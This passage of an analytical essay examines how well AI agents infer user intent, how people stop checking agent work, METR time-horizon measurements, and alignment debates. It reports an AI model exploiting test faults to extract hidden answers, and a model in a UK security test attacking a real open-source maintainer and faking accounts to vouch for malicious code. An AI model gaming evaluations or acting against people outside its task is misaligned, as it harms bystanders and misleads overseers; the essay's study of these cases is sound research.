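Only 13% of the stops were clearly about an underspecified request. Some of the 35% may have been too. Asking the user to choose between two designs can reveal what they want, but it can also leave them with a technical decision that the agent should have made. Requests for passwords are unrelated to the clarification sign.

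Users most often interrupt the agent to supply context or a correction. The number of these interruptions is closer to a count of failures, because in such cases the agent has often neither asked about a gap nor filled it correctly. But it excludes mistakes that users corrected after the turn ended and mistakes that nobody noticed.

These data can't show whether a question was needed, because nobody knows what the agent would have done without the answer. They also can't show whether the agent understood the request correctly. To find that out, someone would have to ask users, preferably some weeks later, whether the finished work was what they had meant.

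### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) extended the record to April 2026, with about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

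Users who knew their subject succeeded more often with Claude Code. Sessions with apparent novices reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level or above. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged it successful and also found hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Sessions with apparent novices were at least partially successful 77% of the time, compared with 91–92% for the more experienced users. These comparisons control for the kind of work, its estimated value, the subject and the month.

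A model that could clarify what a novice wants should narrow this gap, because one signal of expertise was how precisely the user framed directions. It might not close the gap, since novices may also miss errors or never run the tests that would count as evidence. Anthropic also could not see what happened to the work afterwards, including whether anyone used it.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. These tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like.

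That is the closest measure from real use of whether a model is "usually right" about unclear work, but it may not measure how well the model reads intent. In one of the tasks, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access and a little text, and in about two hours it found the debugging setting responsible, work that would normally take two or three days. Claude had to work out how to find the cause, but the goal was clear, so the task didn't test whether it could infer what the engineer wanted.

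The scoring may also overstate the improvement. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as successful if the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. People correct only the mistakes they look for, so if engineers had started to trust the agent and read its work less carefully, they would have made fewer corrections, and measured success might have risen even if the model hadn't changed. The improvement is surely too large for this to explain all of it.

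### What companies tell models to do with unclear requests

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first version's list of defaults, reproduced in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, included "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". The version of 29 October 2026 makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, this requires models to understand what people intend and value instead of simply following instructions literally.

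OpenAI limits how far a model may go in inferring what a user wants. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants help comparing job offers. The model may use a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes another example. A user asks for chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby, and an old order confirmation shows a severe peanut allergy. The model should mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note, rather than order without mentioning it or add the note silently. Mowshowitz thinks the dish is an odd choice, since somebody with that allergy would rarely order it, but agrees with the general point. The document also warns against a model that "privately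 decides what someone 'really' wants".

OpenAI therefore asks for more than the clarification sign requires. A model that correctly infers what a user wants without telling them would satisfy the sign but could still break OpenAI's rule. The company concedes that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, but it also lets developers adjust how often it does so. Its *Prompting best practices* offers two passages that developers can paste into a model's instructions. One tells Claude to infer the most useful likely action and proceed when the user's intent is unclear. The other tells it to stick to research and recommendations until the user explicitly requests a change.

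For long tasks, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises that the model pause only for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or information that only the user has. If nobody is watching, developers can tell it that asking permission "will block the work" and that it should go ahead with reversible steps. For users who want more questions, Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* suggests having Claude interview them about anything ambiguous. It applies the value-of-information rule by suggesting that Claude start with questions whose answers would change the software's architecture.

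How often Claude Code stops to ask is partly a product decision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A company could move the same model between levels by changing when it stops for the user.

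A single sentence in a model's instructions can greatly change its habits. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.2 on how often the model merges duplicated code into one shared function. It did this in under 10% of runs on small coding tasks, but in about 75% when its instructions called it the owner and long-term maintainer of the code. There is no obvious reason why asking questions should be harder to prompt than merging code. The increase came from a change in instructions, so it doesn't show that the model became more capable.

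Some evidence, however, suggests that asking good questions does take ability. Thariq Shihipar built the tool Claude Code uses to show users multiple-choice questions. In *Field Guide to Fable* (2026), he recalls that Claude Opus 4 could barely use it. Opus 4.5 could interview him about a specification with some 40 questions, and more recent models can build a whole report with the questions embedded in it. A model that can't ask good questions therefore has a real limitation, but once it can, the number it asks is little guide to its ability.

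### When a check stops being worthwhile

A similar rule applies to how often people check an agent's work. A check is worthwhile if it takes less time than the error rate multiplied by the time an uncaught error would waste. Suppose that reading through a finished task takes five minutes and an uncaught error wastes an hour. If the agent is wrong 20% of the time, skipping the check loses 12 minutes on average, so the check is worthwhile. At an error rate of 2%, skipping it loses only 1.2 minutes on average, so the check isn't worthwhile.

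| Tasks done correctly | Average loss per unchecked task, if an error wastes 1 hour | Average loss, if an error wastes 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 minutes | 2 hours |
| 90% | 6 minutes | 1 hour |
| 95% | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 98% | 1.2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 99.5% | 0.3 minutes | 3 minutes |

If a check takes five minutes and finds every error, it stops being worthwhile once accuracy reaches about 92% for the less serious errors and 99% for the more serious ones. If it finds only half of the errors, it is worth half as much, and users should stop checking at about 83% and 98%.

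Accuracy and volume then change together. A person who spends a whole working day on five-minute checks gets through roughly 100 tasks. At 80% accuracy, 20 are wrong and the person catches all of them. Without checks, the person's reading speed no longer limits the work, and the agent might do 10,000 tasks. At 98% accuracy, 200 are wrong and nobody catches any. The error rate has fallen to a tenth, but uncaught errors have risen from none to 200. Reducing the total number of errors to 20 would take 99.8% accuracy, and those 20 would still go uncaught.

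This is the strongest argument for treating "usually right" as a turning point in how people use AI. A model that is right 80% of the time is a useful assistant, but people still read its work. At some higher accuracy, which depends on the job, the model is good enough that people stop reading its work, which makes its remaining errors more dangerous.

People may still be right to stop checking. Checking all 10,000 tasks would take 833 hours, and catching the 200 errors would save only 200 hours if each error wastes one hour.

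The calculation changes if a few errors waste far more time than the rest. Suppose that 2 of the 200 lose 1,000 hours each, perhaps by destroying a database, and the others still lose one. The total loss is then 2,198 hours, and checking everything is worthwhile after all. But a user who has done 50 tasks has probably seen about one error, and has only a 1% chance of having seen one of the disasters. They will conclude from experience that errors are rare and minor, and that they can safely stop checking. If the loss falls on someone else, such as a customer or a colleague, the user has even less reason to check.

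### Do people stop checking?

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93% of these requests and, over time, stop paying close attention to what they approve. Willison agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real". The 93% figure is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because careful users would also accept 93% of requests if 93% were fine. The share of bad requests that users accept would be better evidence, and a company could measure it by planting harmless mistakes among the requests, as airports test their screeners with images of fake weapons.

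More experienced users approve fewer actions by hand. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Part of the increase may come from people changing a default they never liked. There may also be a selection effect, since people who distrusted the agent would probably not have stayed for 750 sessions.

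However, experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they still oversee Claude, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving every step. That seems fair, and it fits the break-even rule, because approving each step takes a lot of attention and seldom catches anything. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And an interruption shows only that the user was watching at that moment. The other 91% of turns include both turns the user followed closely and turns that ran unattended.

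The API data are less reassuring. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes labeled tool calls as having human involvement when they had none. If complex tasks go wrong more often, people should want to check them more. They may check them less because approving each of the many steps becomes impractical.

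Human correction still helped a good deal when Anthropic measured it in November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Claude's success rate through the API fell below 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours. In the Claude.ai chat service, where users can correct the model as they go, Anthropic estimated that the rate would fall below 50% only at around 19 hours. People may use the two services for different work, so correction may not explain the whole difference. Both figures predate the large improvements of 2026.

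As agents write code faster, people have more to check. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change first. Looking back, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. A checker that caught the same share of the 200 uncaught errors in the example would reduce them to about 133, while taking almost no human time.

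But a reviewer that reads code can find a bug more easily than a misunderstanding, because code that does the wrong job may have no bugs. OpenAI's rule about visible assumptions would help. If the agent writes "I assumed you meant financial quarters" at the top of a report, the user can check that assumption in a few seconds instead of five minutes, so checking is still worth doing when the agent is right much more often.

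So far the change in use looks gradual. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and that the growth was smooth across model releases. If a new model had pushed many users past their break-even point at once, these stretches of unattended work should have jumped in length. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter, perhaps because the number of users doubled and newcomers gave the agent less freedom. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout.

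Most of this evidence comes from programming, where people can test the result. Anthropic suggests that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, because checking work in those fields can take as much expertise as doing it. The break-even rule also gives a reason to expect the opposite, since people gain more by skipping a check that takes more time. A lawyer who would need three hours to verify a brief may stop checking at a lower level of AI accuracy than a programmer who can run the tests in a minute.

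## METR's time horizon and the meaning of "usually right"

How much work people can safely leave unchecked depends on how often an agent is right, which depends on the length of the task. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI progress, and it offers a way to define "usually right" precisely.

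### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow person distorts less than the ordinary kind. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
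3. It runs the model six times on each task, and people review suspicious runs for cheating.
4. It fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that gives the chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes 80%.

The chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

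A ten-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not the time the agent spends working alone. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. The ten hours are also based on someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and somebody who knew the code well would need less.

### The trend and the latest figures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the trend. The doubling time over the whole period was similar, at 196 days, but it was 131 days counting from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

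The table gives METR's figures for the strongest models on its list. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took them from METR's data file in October 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The third column is a prediction explained below.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the risk of failure were constant | 80% horizon in METR's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4 h) | 95 min | 49 min (21–105 min) |
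| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6 h) | 114 min | 66 min (32–132 min) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6 h) | 232 min | 70 min (27–170 min) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6 h) | 124 min | 90 min (52–159 min) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8 h) | 110 min | 54 min (24–109 min) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1 h) | 5.6 h | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7 h) |

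The list stopped there, so it left out the flagship models of late 2026. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30–40 hours. Ramez Naam relays the estimate in his critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

The intervals are so wide that Claude Opus 4.6 could have a horizon of five hours or of sixty. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The main trouble is at the top of the range. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and it was running out of tasks that models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. According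 to Metavert, five tasks in the set take 16 hours or longer. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating then made results at the top of the range even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If runs with cheating count as failures, as is METR's usual rule, the 50% horizon is about 11 hours. Leaving those runs out gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

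The estimated growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon, but less reliable than it looks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent re-analysis, allowed for errors in the human timings. One plausible error could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The check covers only timing errors, though, and METR's change of tasks in January shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

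Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal gains either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lee puts GPT-4 at 4 minutes and o1, released 21 months later, at 40, which means much of that increase was in the range where difficulty hardly rises.

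METR has since changed its methods. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five demanding tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented a broader update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include more open-ended work and some tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

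### Right how often, and over how much work?

A 50% success rate is too low to count as "usually right". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it a low bar in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, which he wrote after the result for Mythos Preview alarmed people on social media. He also pointed out that nobody had data for success rates of 95% or 99%.

The bar for "usually right" matters because errors compound. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each step has to be right, and the agent can't repair a mistake. An agent that is "usually right" in the sense of getting each step right 90% of the time will complete the whole task correctly only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). At 99% per step it succeeds about 60% of the time, and at 99.9% about 95%.

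The same holds for interpreting what a user wants. A long task leaves many small questions open, such as which customers count as active, whether to keep the old file format, and how much detail the report needs. If a ten-hour job contains 40 such questions and the agent interprets each correctly 95% of the time, it gets all of them right in only 13% of jobs. At 99%, it does so in 67%. Some mistakes won't matter to the user, so these figures understate how often the user would be satisfied. Still, a model that interprets single requests well can misread parts of a long task.

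Agents can also fix their mistakes, which the simple calculation ignores. If an agent errs at 10% of its steps but catches and fixes nine in ten of those errors, it is effectively right 99% of the time, and its success rate over 50 steps rises from 0.5% to 60%. A well-timed clarifying question also helps fix mistakes, specifically those the agent can't detect by running tests because the program runs but doesn't do what the user wanted.

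In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to apply compounding to METR's results. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. The chance of success then decays exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon *h* is its half-life. For a task of length *t*, the chance of success is 0.5^(*t*/*h*), so an agent with a ten-hour horizon succeeds at 20-hour tasks a quarter of the time. The task length it can manage at a success rate *q* is *h* times log₂(1/*q*). That multiplier is 0.32 for 80% and 0.0145 for 99%, so the same agent's horizon is about 3.2 hours at 80% and 9 minutes at 99%.

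### Where the constant-failure model breaks down

Under this model, the 80% horizon is always 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. In METR's data it is 4 to 10 times shorter, typically about 6. Every AI model in the table falls short of its predicted 80% horizon, slightly for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by a factor of more than three for Claude Opus 4.6. The intervals are wide enough that one or two of these gaps could be noise, but all six are in the same direction.

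METR derives both horizons from one fitted curve, and the shape of that curve is an assumption, which weakens the comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a separate check using internal figures. In October, agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the risk of failure were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so agents should have succeeded at about 21% of tasks that take four to eight hours, but they succeeded at 35%. For March, the same assumption predicts 5% for the longer tasks, and the actual figure was 13%. Success falls more slowly with task length than Ord's constant-risk model implies.

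The most likely reason is that tasks differ in more than length. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. OpenAI's agents likewise succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. An agent that lacks a skill will fail even short tasks that need it, which lowers the 80% horizon, but it can complete long tasks fairly easily when it has the right skills.

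This makes high reliability harder to reach than it would be with a constant failure rate. The next table compares Ord's rule with METR's type of curve for a model with a ten-hour horizon. The curve is drawn so that the 80% horizon is one-sixth of the 50% horizon.

| Success rate wanted | Longest task, constant failure | Longest task, METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
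| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 35 minutes |
| 95% | 44 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 1.6 minutes |

The bottom rows of the table are too uncertain to rely on heavily. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could change the answer. (In a set of 100 tasks, one faulty task is enough to hide the difference between 99% and 100%.) But the table shows roughly how much an agent's horizon depends on the success rate that "usually" stands for. In the earlier example of five-minute checks, checking an agent's work stopped being worthwhile once its accuracy reached 92% if errors were minor, or 99% if they were serious. On METR's type of curve, an agent with an advertised horizon of ten hours would reach 92% on tasks of about 25 minutes.

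An average success rate also doesn't show how predictable an agent's failures are. An agent that always fails the same fifth of its tasks and an agent that fails any task one time in five both score 80%. Users can learn to avoid the tasks that the first agent fails. They can rerun the second if they can tell when it has failed, but they can't learn from experience which of its results to distrust. The second kind of unreliability seems common when requests are unclear. In *AM-Bench*, the same agent often succeeded in one run of a task with incomplete instructions and failed in the next.

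So anyone who claims that a model is "usually right" about what people want needs to give at least a success rate, a task length and a description of the requests, and should also specify whether the model has to succeed once or every time.

### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks are clear by design, because the instructions have to be fair to the model and to people with no background in the project, and a program has to score the result. The tasks therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a model can clarify what users want. An agent could reach a one-month time horizon without ever having to interpret an unclear request.

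METR acknowledges that this makes its tasks cleaner than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin uses METR's own list of differences to make a harsher criticism. Automatic scoring discourages tasks that call for value judgements, none of the tasks involve dealing with other agents, few require the agent to conserve resources, and few penalise mistakes. Witkin concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because a model that can't finish a clean ten-hour task is unlikely to finish a messy one of the same length, and coding agents have become much more widely used as horizons have risen steadily. But the graph gives an upper limit on the time horizon for ordinary work, rather than an estimate of it.

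People disagree about how far below that limit agents fall. METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of a program checking part of it. Naam used company data to estimate the length of real research tasks that agents complete successfully 80% of the time, and got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

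Part of that gap comes from the unit of measurement. Researchers know their own projects, and Naam accepts that an expert may need only a tenth of the time that METR's newcomers take. That leaves a factor of three or four. The larger figures are also extrapolations, so extrapolation error may explain some of the rest. More importantly, Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for tasks that researchers had described ambiguously or that nobody could have solved. That adjustment makes sense for a measure of technical skill, but it means that the 16-minute figure, like METR's horizons, largely leaves out the failures that the clarification sign is about.

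Two recent tests come closer to work without a neat specification. In one, from METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged the results. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Doing well required working out what METR needs from an evaluation, which the instructions can't fully state. Still, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below" for models of a year earlier.

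The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general capabilities index. That standard is demanding, and one office is a small sample. Still, these are the flagship models of late 2026, and the result makes it hard to believe that a horizon of dozens of hours carries over to ordinary assignments.

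A tester could combine the two measures by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, giving an agent each task once with full instructions and once as a busy colleague would put it, and calculating a time horizon for each version. If the agent had a ten-hour horizon with full instructions and a one-hour horizon without them, the difference would show how much it loses by misreading people. Coding agents succeeded less often when given partial instructions, which suggests that the gap would be large. The tester would have to time people on the vague version too, since they would also lose time and sometimes guess wrong.

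### The horizon and the clarification sign compared

People outside the companies can observe time horizons because METR measures public models and publishes its data, but they see them late. According to Metavert's summary of METR's report on February and March 2026, the best public model had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and METR judged that the companies' internal models were probably at 16 or more. The clarification sign is easier to test, since anyone can write an unclear request. But only the person who made a request really knows what they meant, and the records of what users asked for and then corrected belong to the companies.

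It is much easier to agree in advance on what counts as a ten-hour horizon than on what counts as understanding people. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon varied more than twentyfold depending on how testers treated cheating. Testers can solve that problem by fixing the scoring rule beforehand, as METR had done, but nobody has fixed a comparable rule for "usually right about what the user meant".

The horizon's greatest strength is lead time. If horizons at every success rate keep doubling every 129 days, METR's current estimate, models will go from finishing ten-hour tasks half the time to finishing them 99% of the time. This would take a little over two years on the constant-failure model and about three on METR's type of curve. That is useful warning of when people can hand over a day's clean technical work without reading it. But people could stop reading much sooner, and the horizon doesn't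 predict when they will. The clarification sign would appear closer to that point, so it gives less notice.

METR's time horizon can give a false alarm only once someone picks a value to treat as an alarm. The horizon rises with every new model, whether or not anything dangerous is near, and a doubling from eight hours to sixteen looks just like a doubling from one to two. The clarification sign is at least meant to be an event, but ordinary product training could trigger it.

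Both can also miss a danger. METR's tasks cover software, machine learning and security, so a sudden gain in persuasion or biology might not show up in the time horizon. And once models pass nearly all the tasks, the time horizon can no longer track further gains, even though that is when it is most needed.

Choosing a value wouldn't entirely solve the problem of when to act. Suppose a government had decided in 2025 to respond when a public model reached a 50% horizon of eight hours, a full working day. Claude Opus 4.5 might have reached it in November, since its interval runs up to 10.4 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 probably did in February, with a best estimate of 12 hours, but its interval starts at 5.3. Mythos Preview, in April, was the first model whose whole interval lay above eight hours. The government would have spent about five months unsure whether the threshold had been reached, and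 the horizon would have doubled in that time.

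## Agents that understand a request and still overstep it

The time horizon and the clarification sign both measure what a model can do, not whether it will keep to limits that its user takes for granted. Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about whether a model that understands what people mean, and so should know what they would object to, will also keep to those limits. A series of incidents in 2026 let them test this question on working systems.

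### Knowing and caring

In the early 2010s, some critics of AI risk argued that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to know that nobody wanted it to be. In *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013), Rob Bensinger agreed that such a machine would understand its makers very well, but argued that understanding a wish is different from having a motive to grant it. Similarly, a tax adviser may know exactly what a legislature meant by a rule and still look for ways around it.

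The argument also depends on the order of events. People have to give a machine its goals while it is too simple to help them choose the right ones. By the time it can explain what they should have written, it already has goals, and if those are wrong, it may have no reason to correct them. Ordering it to "do what I mean" has the same problem, because somebody first has to make that its goal.

Matthew Barnett, who has worked at Epoch AI, thinks language models have weakened this case. Around 2015, many people expected it to be hard to build a general AI that follows human values. Barnett argues that models trained to follow instructions are a weak version of that. Critics usually answer that they never doubted AI would understand people, only that it would care. But Barnett's claim is that the models do what people intended, let people shut them down, and don't pursue long-term goals that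 nobody trained into them. He doesn't consider the problem solved, but thinks people should now expect it to be noticeably easier.

Companies now use language models to judge the behaviour of other models during training, which also supports Barnett's side. So a fairly good account of what people mean can exist before a new system gets its goals, which Bensinger's order of events didn't allow for.

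The best reply to Barnett is that pessimists also predicted good behaviour. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a period in which smarter systems are safer, until they become so capable that the pattern reverses. In Bostrom's main example the AI only pretends to cooperate, and Barnett reasonably objects that current models don't seem to be pretending. But Bostrom also describes an AI that sincerely pursues a slightly wrong goal and behaves well as long as ordinary helpfulness is the best way it knows to reach that goal.

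If both sides expected weak systems to behave well, seeing them do so is only modest evidence. Suppose someone thinks alignment, getting AI to act reliably as people intend, is equally likely to be easy or hard. They expect well-behaved chatbots with 95% probability if alignment is easy and 70% if it is hard. Seeing such chatbots should then raise their estimate that alignment is easy from 50% to 58%.

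Barnett also predicted that models, which were barely agents at the time, would stay about as easy to correct over the next few years as they learned to act on their own. Critics doubted this but struggled to name a test that would come before it was too late. By 2026 agents were carrying out long tasks alone, so part of the forecast could be checked.

### Do what I mean, and check

The alignment researcher Seth Herd treats the gap between knowing what people want and caring about it as a design problem. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, he proposes building a system whose only goal is to "do what I mean and check". It would learn what people tend to mean by what they say, which is easier than learning everything they value. It would carry out instructions as people meant them, remain open to new ones, and check with a person before doing anything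 consequential.

Herd models the agent on a good employee. When asked for a report for the first time, this employee repeats back what it will contain, where the figures will come from and when it will be ready. When told to increase sales of one product, the employee doesn't do it at the expense of another. Even when certain that the boss wants a holiday, the employee asks before arranging one.

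Under this plan, clarification is the safety measure. The builders don't have to get the system's goal exactly right at the start, because they can ask it how it would interpret various commands, and shut it down and retrain it if they dislike the answers. OpenAI has tried a small version of this. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training GPT-5 to admit its limits or ask for clarification when a task is impossibly large or underspecified. The training was meant to reduce deception by giving the model an alternative to pretending it had finished.

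Herd concedes several difficulties. If the system is deceptive from the start, its answers to the builders' questions are worthless. If it takes obedience to an extreme, it might seize power so that it can carry out future orders better. The people who give the orders would also hold enormous power, and Herd thinks the most likely outcome is that the technical side succeeds but society fails to handle the result. The plan also needs months or years between near-human and superhuman AI so that people can keep up with the checking.

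Herd estimates that current models understand what people mean more than 90% of the time, and suggests that this might be enough if people question the system diligently. But at 90% accuracy per question, an agent facing 40 open questions in a long job would get all of them right only about 1.5% of the time. It would have to ask often, but Claude Code's users already approve 93% of its requests and pay less attention over time.

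An agent also checks only if it recognises that its next action needs a check. It may be able to say that an action is harmful when asked, yet never raise the matter while it works. A British test in July 2026 produced a detailed example.

### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several of them a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on and removed the models' usual safeguards against hacking to test the limits of their abilities. It found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Mythos 5 did this in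 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried the methods the exercise intended and failed. It then wrongly concluded that a stranger's open-source project was part of the simulated network, and submitted malicious code to it. When the project's maintainer rejected the code, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to vouch for the code. The maintainer refused again, and the session ran out of time. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

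A model might do this in good faith if it mistakenly believed that everyone it met was part of the game. AISI and Anthropic both tested that explanation by replaying the run with different information.

### What the replays showed

When a long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, the agent continues from a summary of its own work. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator making up the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

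With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run, either by preparing it or by carrying it out. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, and the model still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

I agree with Järviniemi and colleagues that those three runs are worrying. But the order did stop the other 22, after 16 statements of fact had stopped none. Mythos 5 mostly obeyed an explicit limit, but it failed to infer from the facts that a limit applied. The agents in *AM-Bench* failed in the same way when their instructions left out a constraint.

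Anthropic replayed the full transcript and found that timing made a large difference. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) gives the main figures.

| What the researchers changed | When | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Anthropic) | Before the attack | Started it in 83% of replays |
| Added a warning that real people could be harmed (Anthropic) | Before the attack | Started it in 13% |
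| Nothing (Anthropic) | During the attack | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| Added evidence that the developers were real (Anthropic) | During the attack | Stopped in 5% |
| Added 16 statements that the target was real (AISI) | Just before submitting the code | Continued in 25 of 25 runs |
| Added the same statements and an order not to attack (AISI) | Just before submitting the code | Continued in 3 of 25 runs |

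AISI's finding that the truth made no difference therefore applies to a model that had already settled on its plan. Anthropic calls the effect "momentum". After several steps, the agent treated the plan as sound in its own progress notes, and later evidence hardly affected it. For clarification to work as a safety measure, then, a question or correction has to come before the agent commits itself. Gulati and colleagues found something similar with ordinary work, where an agent that learned its goal late often gained little from knowing it.

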